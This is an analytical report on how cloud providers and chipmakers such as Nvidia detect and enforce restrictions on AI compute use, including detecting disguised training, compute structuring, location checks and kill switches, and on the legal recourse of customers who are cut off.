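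Some of those runs were training in disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and then updated the classifier to recognise them. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a type of disguise new to the current one. When disguised training was spread over several chips, detection was at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari take this as evidence that the defender has the advantage where it matters most. That may be right, but their largest machines had eight chips, a tiny fraction of a leading developer's cluster, and they designed both the attacks and the defence.

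A provider can use built-in readings to check its customers because it controls the underlying machine. A regulator that distrusts the provider cannot rely on those readings, since whoever controls the software could forge them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings from the probe, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The probe's readings are much harder to forge, but someone has to install and guard the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on others.

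In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that a chip draws during permitted work and built a detector that flags anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the model was generating text and 0.1% when the chip was idle.

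The weakness of this method is the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm sounded almost constantly during idle periods, which made the mistake obvious. But when the reference contained training, the detector could miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. The method would probably suit a data centre that does the same work for months better than a cloud customer that changes its software every week.

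Progress in AI may also make the distinction between training a model and running it less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers increasingly improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) is becoming more powerful. A rule that restricts only large training runs could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous. The remote access rule avoids this problem by counting compute used for either purpose.

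### Proof without inspection

Cryptographic methods could let a provider verify more about a customer's workload while seeing less of its code and data. Many recent AI chips, including the H100, have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the owner of the machine. This makes it harder for the provider to see what a customer is running, but the environment can also produce a signed statement about what ran inside it. A customer could then prove, for example, that it had carried out a required safety test, and the provider would see only the result.

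Heim and colleagues consider this promising but say that nobody has fully validated it in commercial use. Even with better cryptography, a proof covers only the work that the customer chooses to prove, so the provider would still need compute accounting to find out whether the customer's other chips were doing something else.

### Splitting work across accounts and providers

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have avoided the reports by breaking large sums into smaller ones. This is known as structuring, and AI developers could split up their compute use in the same way.

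If a developer opens several accounts with one provider, the provider has a reasonable chance of connecting them through payment details, ownership or internet addresses. A developer who splits a run among several providers is harder to detect. If the 10²⁶-operation run is divided equally among five providers, each sees 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20% of the threshold and below the 50% warning level.

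If the developer uses the five providers one after another, a provider may detect it from the size of the cluster. Each provider would rent out 48,000 H100s for 12 days. The total compute each one supplies is small, but few customers need so many chips at once. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it has used.

A developer that uses all five at once needs only 9,600 chips from each. The sites must then exchange updates to the model, and providers might notice the traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods need much less of this communication. INTELLECT-1, for example, was trained on computers connected over the internet, and its sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting a run this way has become significantly more feasible, but that it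 is uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. Rahman and Tajdari observe that this optimism depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. The providers also have to share what they know, since no single one sees the whole run.

American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals. Egan and Heim suggest asking the authorities for guidance, as happened with information about cyberattacks. They also propose *private set intersection*, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Alternatively, each provider could report to the government, which would do the matching but would also learn a good deal about many customers that had done nothing wrong.

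None of this helps with a provider that stays outside the scheme. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, governments might limit those clusters' memory or size, or ask internet service providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures would extend monitoring to many more people, and according to the paper, competent adversaries might still get around the traffic checks.

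### False alarms and automatic cut-offs

A test can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. A provider might have 50,000 customers, 10 of whom are breaking a rule. A test that detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9 or 10 violators and about 500 lawful customers. Fewer than 2% of the flagged customers would have broken the rule.

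The table compares this with two other cases. The second row uses Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and assumes that all 50,000 customers have said they are not training, so any training is a violation. In the third row, the provider first uses its billing records to exclude every customer too small to break the rule, which leaves 200 customers.

| Customers tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Violators flagged | Lawful customers flagged | Violators among those flagged |
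|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 9.9 | 1,530 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 83% |

The first and third rows use the same test. The result improves so much only because the provider applies the test to fewer lawful customers. This supports Egan and Heim's choice of a high threshold. A low threshold brings in many more lawful customers, so most alarms will be false unless violations are also common among the customers it adds.

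The table also assumes that the provider tests each customer once, but continuous monitoring creates many more opportunities for error. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and a real system would combine the readings from many chips. Still, a provider could not act on each alarm separately.

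A second test is less useful if it tends to make the same errors as the first. It often will, since both may misclassify an unusual but lawful workload. A person who asks the customer for an explanation brings in new information, which another automatic reading of the same chips may not.

The provider can also make the test stricter or more lenient, but a test that misses fewer violations raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a provider would want to avoid bothering paying customers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm leads to a report to the regulator. Being cut off is usually worse for the customer than being reported. In the first row of the table, automatic suspension would cut off about 53 lawful customers for every violator, so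 an alarm of this kind is a good reason to investigate an account but not to suspend it.

### From refusal to deletion

The mildest way to deny service is to refuse a new customer, who loses no work and can look for another provider. But the provider has no record of the applicant's behaviour, so it must decide from identity, ownership and stated purpose alone.

The next measure is a cap on the customer's quota, the number of chips it may rent at once. The customer can continue on a smaller scale, and the provider can raise the cap again after an investigation. A quota suits the remote access rule particularly well because it keeps the customer below a threshold that depends on the number of chips. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could slow a suspicious workload while investigating.

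Pausing a job is more serious, and the effect depends on the job. A training run can resume later from its last saved copy, but the customer may still have to pay for the idle machines under its contract. At $5 per chip-hour, a cluster of 48,000 chips costs almost $5.8 million a day. If the job is running a model that serves the public, users lose the service at once.

Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs with that provider, lawful or not, and may also lock the customer out of its stored data. Heim and colleagues rate suspension as highly feasible and say that providers already do it widely. Blocking a single model is much harder, because the provider generally cannot identify the model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that suspects one model among many may therefore have to suspend the whole account.

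Deleting the customer's data is the harshest step, since nobody can reverse it unless the customer has copies elsewhere. It could destroy a model that took months to train, along with logs the customer would need to show that it broke no rule and that a regulator might want as evidence. Even when a violation is certain, the provider can usually achieve as much by keeping the data and blocking the customer's access to it.

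## How does a chipmaker enforce rules on chips it has already sold?

A chipmaker can make a customer's next purchase depend on how the customer has used the chips it already bought. It cannot take back a chip it has sold, and Nvidia says it has no way to switch one off remotely. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly removed more than half of its approved buyers in Asia, told cloud companies to limit their Chinese business and stopped server shipments to four countries. Nvidia has not confirmed these reports, which rest on unnamed sources, but it has confirmed that neoclouds outside the United States will have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are.

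### Why customers comply

A neocloud has to keep buying new chips because its customers want the fastest ones. Nvidia's chips are scarce, so Nvidia decides who has to wait for them as well as who may buy them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, official Nvidia Cloud Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia can therefore put pressure on a cloud company without refusing to sell to it, since a company that loses its partner status may get its chips later than its competitors do.

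Switching server makers is unlikely to help. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, also depend on Nvidia for supply, so they have a strong incentive to withhold an order if Nvidia tells them to.

Nvidia also controls technical support and repairs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that smugglers can get neither and that data centres built with diverted chips will fail, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). He was probably too confident, since at least one buyer apparently wanted the chips even without Nvidia's help. Bloomberg later found servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that they had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control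 Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

All of these threats work best on a company that expects to buy again. A shell company set up to make one purchase has no future orders to lose. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified shell companies as one of the smuggling routes in a study of transactions between 2022 and 2025. Nvidia therefore has less power over the buyers most likely to be fronts for smugglers than over established cloud companies, and it has to catch such buyers before it sells to them.

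Turning buyers away is also expensive. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story republished by CNA. Some of that revenue came from Taiwan and China, but the figure is a rough guide to what strict checks in the region could cost.

### From the white list to the shipment halt

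The evidence for Nvidia's restrictions varies:

| When | Restriction | Evidence | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in July 2026 | Nvidia removes more than half of its Asian customers from its list of approved buyers | Three unnamed people, in the Financial Times | No immediate response |
| Introduced in the summer, reported in the autumn | Cloud companies must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times | A statement that neither confirms nor denies it |
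| Reported in the autumn | Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must use Fleet Intelligence to become official partners | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg | Not immediately available for comment |
| Reported in late November | Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Three unnamed people, in the Financial Times | Declined to comment |
| 30 November | Neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's own announcement | Confirmed |

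The Financial Times calls Nvidia's list of approved buyers a "white list". In Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centres, verified their contracts and interviewed the companies that would use the compute, according to Nair in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. More than half of the previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review, but they can make changes and reapply. Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

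If the report is accurate, Nvidia handles enforcement itself by investigating customers, deciding whether they pass, refusing to sell to those that fail, and considering any new applications. The Commerce Department reportedly provides oversight and political backing, so a customer that Nvidia removes may find it hard to tell whether the reason was company policy or an official request.

The 51% instruction is even less clear. Nvidia's sales representatives and regional managers passed it on verbally, according to the Financial Times's sources, as relayed in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. It applies worldwide, but only to future agreements. There seems to be no official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. It is also unclear what the 51% measures. TechRadar refers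 to 51% of a cloud company's revenue, while The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, refers to 51% of its services. The difference could matter if Chinese customers pay higher prices, because they might use 45% of a company's compute and still bring in 55% of its revenue.

In response to the report, Nvidia said that US policy encourages cloud companies "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese customers. A representative of a Singapore-based cloud company told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", because it was difficult to find enough customers elsewhere.

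Bloomberg then reported the condition for partner status. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, Fleet Intelligence remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners in Southeast Asia would have to join to keep their status.

A week after the remote access rule took effect, Dell and Supermicro were telling buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to the story that CNA republished. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said a mechanism existed to release the servers eventually, but gave no date.

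Some of this is ordinary compliance, since the rule requires a licence for those countries. But the rule exempts American recipients, and the reports describe a halt by country, with no exception for American buyers. If Nvidia also held back those buyers' orders, it went further than the law required.

The effects quickly spread beyond the buyers. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to lease compute to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. After the disruption, some of the project's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Aolani and ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times's requests for comment.

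On 30 November Nvidia announced what it called an expansion of its compliance programmes. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that Huang was due to face questions in Congress the next day. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use Fleet Intelligence so that BIS can verify the identity and location of their hardware during audits. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and apply the remote access rule worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia supports legislation to formally authorise the new restrictions.

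Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or disclosed any penalty for a neocloud that refuses to comply. Presumably it would stop selling chips to that neocloud or fill other customers' orders first.

### How Nvidia's 51% compares with BIS's half

BIS also sets the threshold at half in its interpretation of the 2023 rule. Nvidia seems to have issued its instruction first. The Financial Times's sources say it did so in the summer, and BIS does not appear to have made its interpretation public before the remote access rule in November.

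The resemblance may be a coincidence, since half is an obvious threshold. Nvidia's lawyers may have read the 2023 rule the same way BIS did, or officials may have shared their view privately while overseeing the white list. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

Nvidia's limit applies to all of a cloud company's Chinese customers combined, apparently across all its data centres, whereas BIS's test applies to one dominant customer at one data centre. For example, a cloud company could have two data centres of equal size, one that rents 80% of its compute to a single Chinese company and one with no Chinese customers. Chinese business would be 40% of the total, which is within Nvidia's limit, but the first data centre would fail BIS's test. A company with one data centre and three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 20% of the compute, would break Nvidia's limit at 60% but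 pass BIS's test if BIS counts each customer separately.

Neither percentage limits the absolute number of chips, whereas the remote access rule has a threshold of about 758 H100s. A company whose only data centre has 20,000 H100s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, but that is almost 13 times the legal threshold. Nvidia's limit is stricter than the legal one for a company with a single data centre of fewer than about 1,550 H100s, because 49% of that number is about 758. Nvidia's limit therefore now matters mainly for small providers, and a large provider that relied on it could break the law.

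### How Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, mainly as a tool for running data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and utilisation, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where the customer can look for faulty or underused chips. Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it.

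Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. If Nvidia sees one of its chips in a forbidden country, it has no technical means of stopping the chip.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia estimates a chip's location by combining the chip's readings with network latency, the time a message takes to travel between two computers. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a server and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the server is at most 500 km away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

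A fast reply can therefore prove that a server is not in Shanghai, but a slow one proves much less, because congestion or an indirect route could delay a message from the building next door. Measurements from several cities narrow down where the server could be. However, Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

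A smuggler might also leave another computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. *Attestation* could help prevent this. A chip attests to its identity by signing a message with a secret key that no other machine has, so the substitute computer cannot produce the right answer. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

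Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The 30 November requirement partly answers this objection, since Nvidia knows roughly how many chips each neocloud has bought and can ask about any that do not report. A missing report is a reason to send an inspector, but it does not prove smuggling, because the chip may be broken, switched off or still in its box.

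The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, such as the research projects through which some restricted chips have reached China. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, even if all of them were B300s. Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

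A more basic limitation is that a chip's location does not show who is using it, as the Shenzhen University case illustrates. Fleet Intelligence may help Nvidia find smuggled chips, but the remote access rule is mostly about rented ones. For those, Nvidia still depends on contracts, interviews and the checks that cloud companies run on their customers.

### Should the law require location checks or remote disabling?

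Nvidia can impose Fleet Intelligence only on companies that want something from it, whereas a law could cover every exporter and buyer. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. In late November 2026, bipartisan export-control bills were on track to be attached to the year-end defence legislation, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, but it is unclear whether the Chip Security Act was among them.

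Some policymakers have gone further and suggested a "kill switch" that would let someone disable an exported chip remotely. This would give a chipmaker something like a cloud provider's power to withdraw compute. The best argument for it is that it is the only threat discussed here that would work on a shell company that doesn't care about future orders.

Nvidia opposes kill switches, saying that its chips have none and that the law should not require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The security objection is serious. Anyone who stole the means of disabling chips could shut down lawful data centres, perhaps thousands at once, and a software fault might do the same by accident. Mistakes would also do more harm than they do now, because a customer that Nvidia wrongly refuses to supply still has its old chips,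 while one whose chips Nvidia wrongly disables may have no working chips at all.

Building tracking or remote controls into chips could also hurt sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, might contain such features. Huang denied it. Beijing still urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia reportedly asked its suppliers to stop work on it, as Patria.cz's *Nvidia zastavuje výrobu čipů H20 pro čínský trh* recounts. Suspicion was probably not Beijing's only reason, since it also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Still, the episode suggests that even a rumour of remote control can put sales at risk, and a control required by American law would worry buyers in many other countries.

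These objections are much weaker against location checks alone. A chip can report its location without giving anyone the ability to shut the chip down, as Fleet Intelligence already does. Customers would lose some privacy, and a check that relied on software they control would need protection against tampering.

### Megaspeed and the limits of a seller's investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is for a seller to investigate a large buyer. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

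In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to a government statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Yet in November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

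Senators pressed Jensen Huang on this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the list, and that he himself could not recall when he found out, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

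The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Nvidia could have stopped selling as a precaution, without evidence that any chips were missing. But "no diversion" sounds like the result of an investigation that had cleared everyone, and it is strange to say that five months after cutting off a customer under investigation for diversion.

Huang has also said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. The $4.6 billion figure measures purchases, not missing chips, so it does not refute him, and neither Nvidia nor its critics appear to have published a chip-by-chip count. Counting the chips would have been a large task. At about $600,000 for a rack of B300s, the international price TechRadar gives, $4.6 billion would buy more than 7,600 racks, though Megaspeed's purchases probably included other hardware.

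Even an accurate count shows only that the chips were there on the day of the count. In a separate case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummy server shells and sent the real machines onward after inspections.

Nvidia also had a conflict of interest in investigating Megaspeed, because any finding against Megaspeed would have cost Nvidia a large customer. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). US officials suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. In his written testimony, Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026).

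Lawmakers who questioned Teter in private doubted afterward that Nvidia's checks had been rigorous. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang told the Senate that he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently.

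BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Senator Pete Ricketts and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Supporters of private enforcement could cite Nvidia's earlier action, though Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records. Its internal list also did not warn other suppliers, whereas the Entity List is public and binds all of them.

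*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In his written testimony, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia can ask to inspect a data centre and stop selling to an owner who refuses, but it needs the government's help because it cannot compel a bank to hand over payment records or the owner of a shell company to testify under oath.

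## What can a customer do after being cut off?

A customer that loses its compute usually has to rely on its contract with the supplier, and standard cloud contracts let the supplier suspend service at once. The constitutional right to due process rarely helps because it binds governments, not companies. The customer can ask a court to restore the service, but a US court refused to do so for the social network Parler in 2021. The Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy got its Microsoft services back in 2025, two days after a court in Delhi took up its case and before any ruling. If BIS denies an export licence, the applicant can appeal to the agency, but when a supplier refuses a customer on its own judgement, the customer has no government decision to appeal.

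### What due process would require

Due process requires notice, reasons, a hearing, a neutral review and a remedy for mistakes. American courts have worked out what most of these mean for household electricity, a fairly close parallel to compute.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft bought a house with two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the city's utility sent them two bills a month. The utility cut off their service five times in about a year for non-payment. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody could explain the double billing or tell her how to dispute it.

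The Court held that the utility had violated due process. Its "final notice" warned customers that they would lose service but did not tell them how to protest. The Court also required the utility to let customers take complaints to a designated employee with the power to correct mistakes. The chance to sue was not enough, partly because losing an essential service for any length of time does harm that a later judgment cannot undo, and partly because most billing disputes were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A large AI developer, whose compute can cost millions of dollars a day, would have enough at stake to hire a lawyer, but a later judgment still could not undo the harm from losing service.

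A private cut-off can fall short on every element. Most cloud contracts require notice, but it may arrive only hours before the suspension. A supplier may give no reasons, perhaps because it is acting on a confidential tip or does not want to reveal how it detects violations. Some rules, such as Nvidia's reported 51% instruction, are unwritten, so a customer turned away under them has no text to dispute. The customer can complain to an account manager, who may have no power to reverse the decision. Anyone who does have that power works for the company that made the decision, so they are not neutral.

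The amount of procedure that due process requires depends on the circumstances. In the Crafts' case, the Court weighed the customer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the utility's interests. For compute, the first two favour the customer, since a cut-off can stop a company's whole business and automatic screening can flag far more lawful customers than violators. The third is harder to judge, because a developer that keeps its chips during a dispute might finish training a dangerous model, whereas a family that keeps its electricity while disputing a bill endangers nobody. A fair procedure could therefore allow immediate suspension in urgent cases if a hearing followed quickly.

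### Why the Constitution does not bind a supplier

The Crafts could invoke due process because their utility belonged to the city. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled against a customer of a private utility. Catherine Jackson lost her electricity in October 1971, four days after a company employee told her someone had tampered with the meter. She argued that the company owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay.

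The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what states may do, and the Court held that Metropolitan Edison's decision to cut off Jackson was not the state's, so it never decided whether the company had treated her fairly. The Court reached this result even though the company was heavily regulated and had at least a partial monopoly. Pennsylvania's regulator had also allowed the company's rule on disconnecting customers to take effect, but it had not ordered the company to disconnect anyone. Jackson would have needed to show a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the cut-off itself.

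This reasoning is bad for compute customers. A hyperscaler is less regulated than an electric utility and has more competitors. If it drops a lawful customer because the remote access rule makes that customer look risky, it is making a choice the law leaves to it. The answer would probably be different if BIS ordered it to drop a particular customer, because the government would then be responsible for the cut-off.

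Even then, two obstacles would remain. The Crafts had a protected interest in their electricity because Tennessee law let a utility cut off service only for good cause. A cloud customer whose contract lets the provider end the service at will has a much weaker claim. Many affected customers are also foreign, and US courts have generally held that a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim due process there. This limitation is serious because the remote access rule applies only to data centres abroad.

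### When officials act through a company

A customer may have a constitutional claim against an official who pressures a supplier into cutting it off. The main cases concern the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission pressured book distributors not to carry titles it considered objectionable, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. The commission could not punish the distributors itself, but the Supreme Court held that their compliance was not voluntary because they reasonably understood the commission as threatening legal action.

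*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) is closer to a supplier's cut-off. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising website that he blamed for sex trafficking. Both companies stopped within days. A federal appeals court found that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment, even though he had no authority to regulate card companies. It ordered him to stop pressuring them but did not require Visa or Mastercard to take Backpage back as a customer.

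The most recent of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurance companies and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them her agency would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA.

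The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's authority and words, and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. The illegality of some of the NRA's insurance programmes did not help Vullo's defence.

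A chipmaker that needs export licences depends on BIS much as an insurer depends on its regulator. Suppose an official hinted that licences would come faster if the chipmaker stopped supplying a developer whose chatbot criticised the government. The developer would have a strong case under *Vullo*. If the official instead objected to the developer's Chinese owners, the case would be much weaker, because the purpose would not be to suppress speech. Foreign developers have a further problem, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

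The developer would also have to find out about the hint, whereas the NRA could point to published letters and a press release.

Winning on the principle may not bring compensation either. In July 2025 the Second Circuit held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), the court stressed the "markedly attenuated link" between lawful enforcement against a business partner and harm to the NRA's own speech. On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Almost eight years after Vullo's letters, the NRA had established an important rule but could not collect damages from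 her for the alleged coercion. Future plaintiffs may do better, because officials can no longer easily claim that the law was unclear.

### What cloud contracts allow

Most customers will have to argue from their contract. *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, gives the clearest account of how a hyperscaler's terms work in a dispute. It quotes the agreement Parler signed with AWS in June 2018.

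One clause let either side end the agreement if the other committed a serious breach and failed to correct it within 30 days. The next clause let AWS end it "immediately upon notice" whenever AWS had the right to suspend the service, which it had if it determined that the customer was "in breach of this Agreement". Any breach could therefore remove the 30-day protection. AWS could easily find a breach, because its acceptable use policy prohibited content that was illegal, abusive or "otherwise objectionable".

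Recent versions of Google Cloud's standard terms are somewhat more generous. Google normally asks a customer to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy and may suspend the service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. But it can suspend the service immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires this, which is the likely ground in an export-control case. If the customer asks for the reason, Google will give it unless the law forbids this.

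Both companies' standard terms also limit what a customer can recover, generally to the amount it paid in the 12 months before the problem arose, and exclude lost profits. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a month and loses its service after two months. It could recover at most $20 million, even if it lost a product worth $200 million because of the interruption. The cap is lowest for new customers, who have paid the least and whom a provider may find hardest to judge correctly. The largest developers can negotiate better terms, but a start-up that signs up online usually cannot.

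In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, one of the two lawyers commenting on the case calls hosting agreements "notoriously one-sided". He thinks it unfair that a breach could cancel the 30-day period so easily, though he agrees that AWS could suspend Parler at once. Goldman is less sympathetic and thinks Parler should not have depended on a single company for a service it could not operate without. That advice is sensible for a website, but a developer that needs tens of thousands of linked chips may be unable to keep a second cluster in reserve.

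A customer that a supplier turns away at the outset is worse off than one cut off later, because it has no contract to enforce. Companies are mostly free to choose their customers. Competition law makes exceptions, for instance when a supplier conspires with a customer's rival, but such cases are hard to prove.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, removed little of what its users posted. AWS said it had repeatedly complained in late 2020 and early 2021 about posts that encouraged violence. Parler said AWS had seemed willing to work with it and even interested in expanding the relationship.

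On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Parler's user numbers then surged, and it later admitted having a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective way of complying with AWS's terms and that Parler's content might lead to more violence. Parler went offline during the night of 10 January.

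Parler sued the next morning and asked for an emergency order to restore its service. It claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to reduce competition, broken the contract by not allowing 30 days to correct the problem, and interfered with Parler's business. Parler had not shown that it had tried to notify AWS of the motion, so the court ordered it to notify AWS. This gave AWS a chance to respond before the court could order anything, though AWS's contract did not require it to give Parler a similar chance before cutting off service.

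Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing on 14 January and refused the order a week later. She found no evidence of a conspiracy, and noted that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. On the contract, she relied on the clause that let AWS act immediately, and on the fact that Parler had not denied breaking the rules. She accepted that Parler's injuries "may be irreparable", but Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm. She also thought that making AWS host violent content would be against the public interest.

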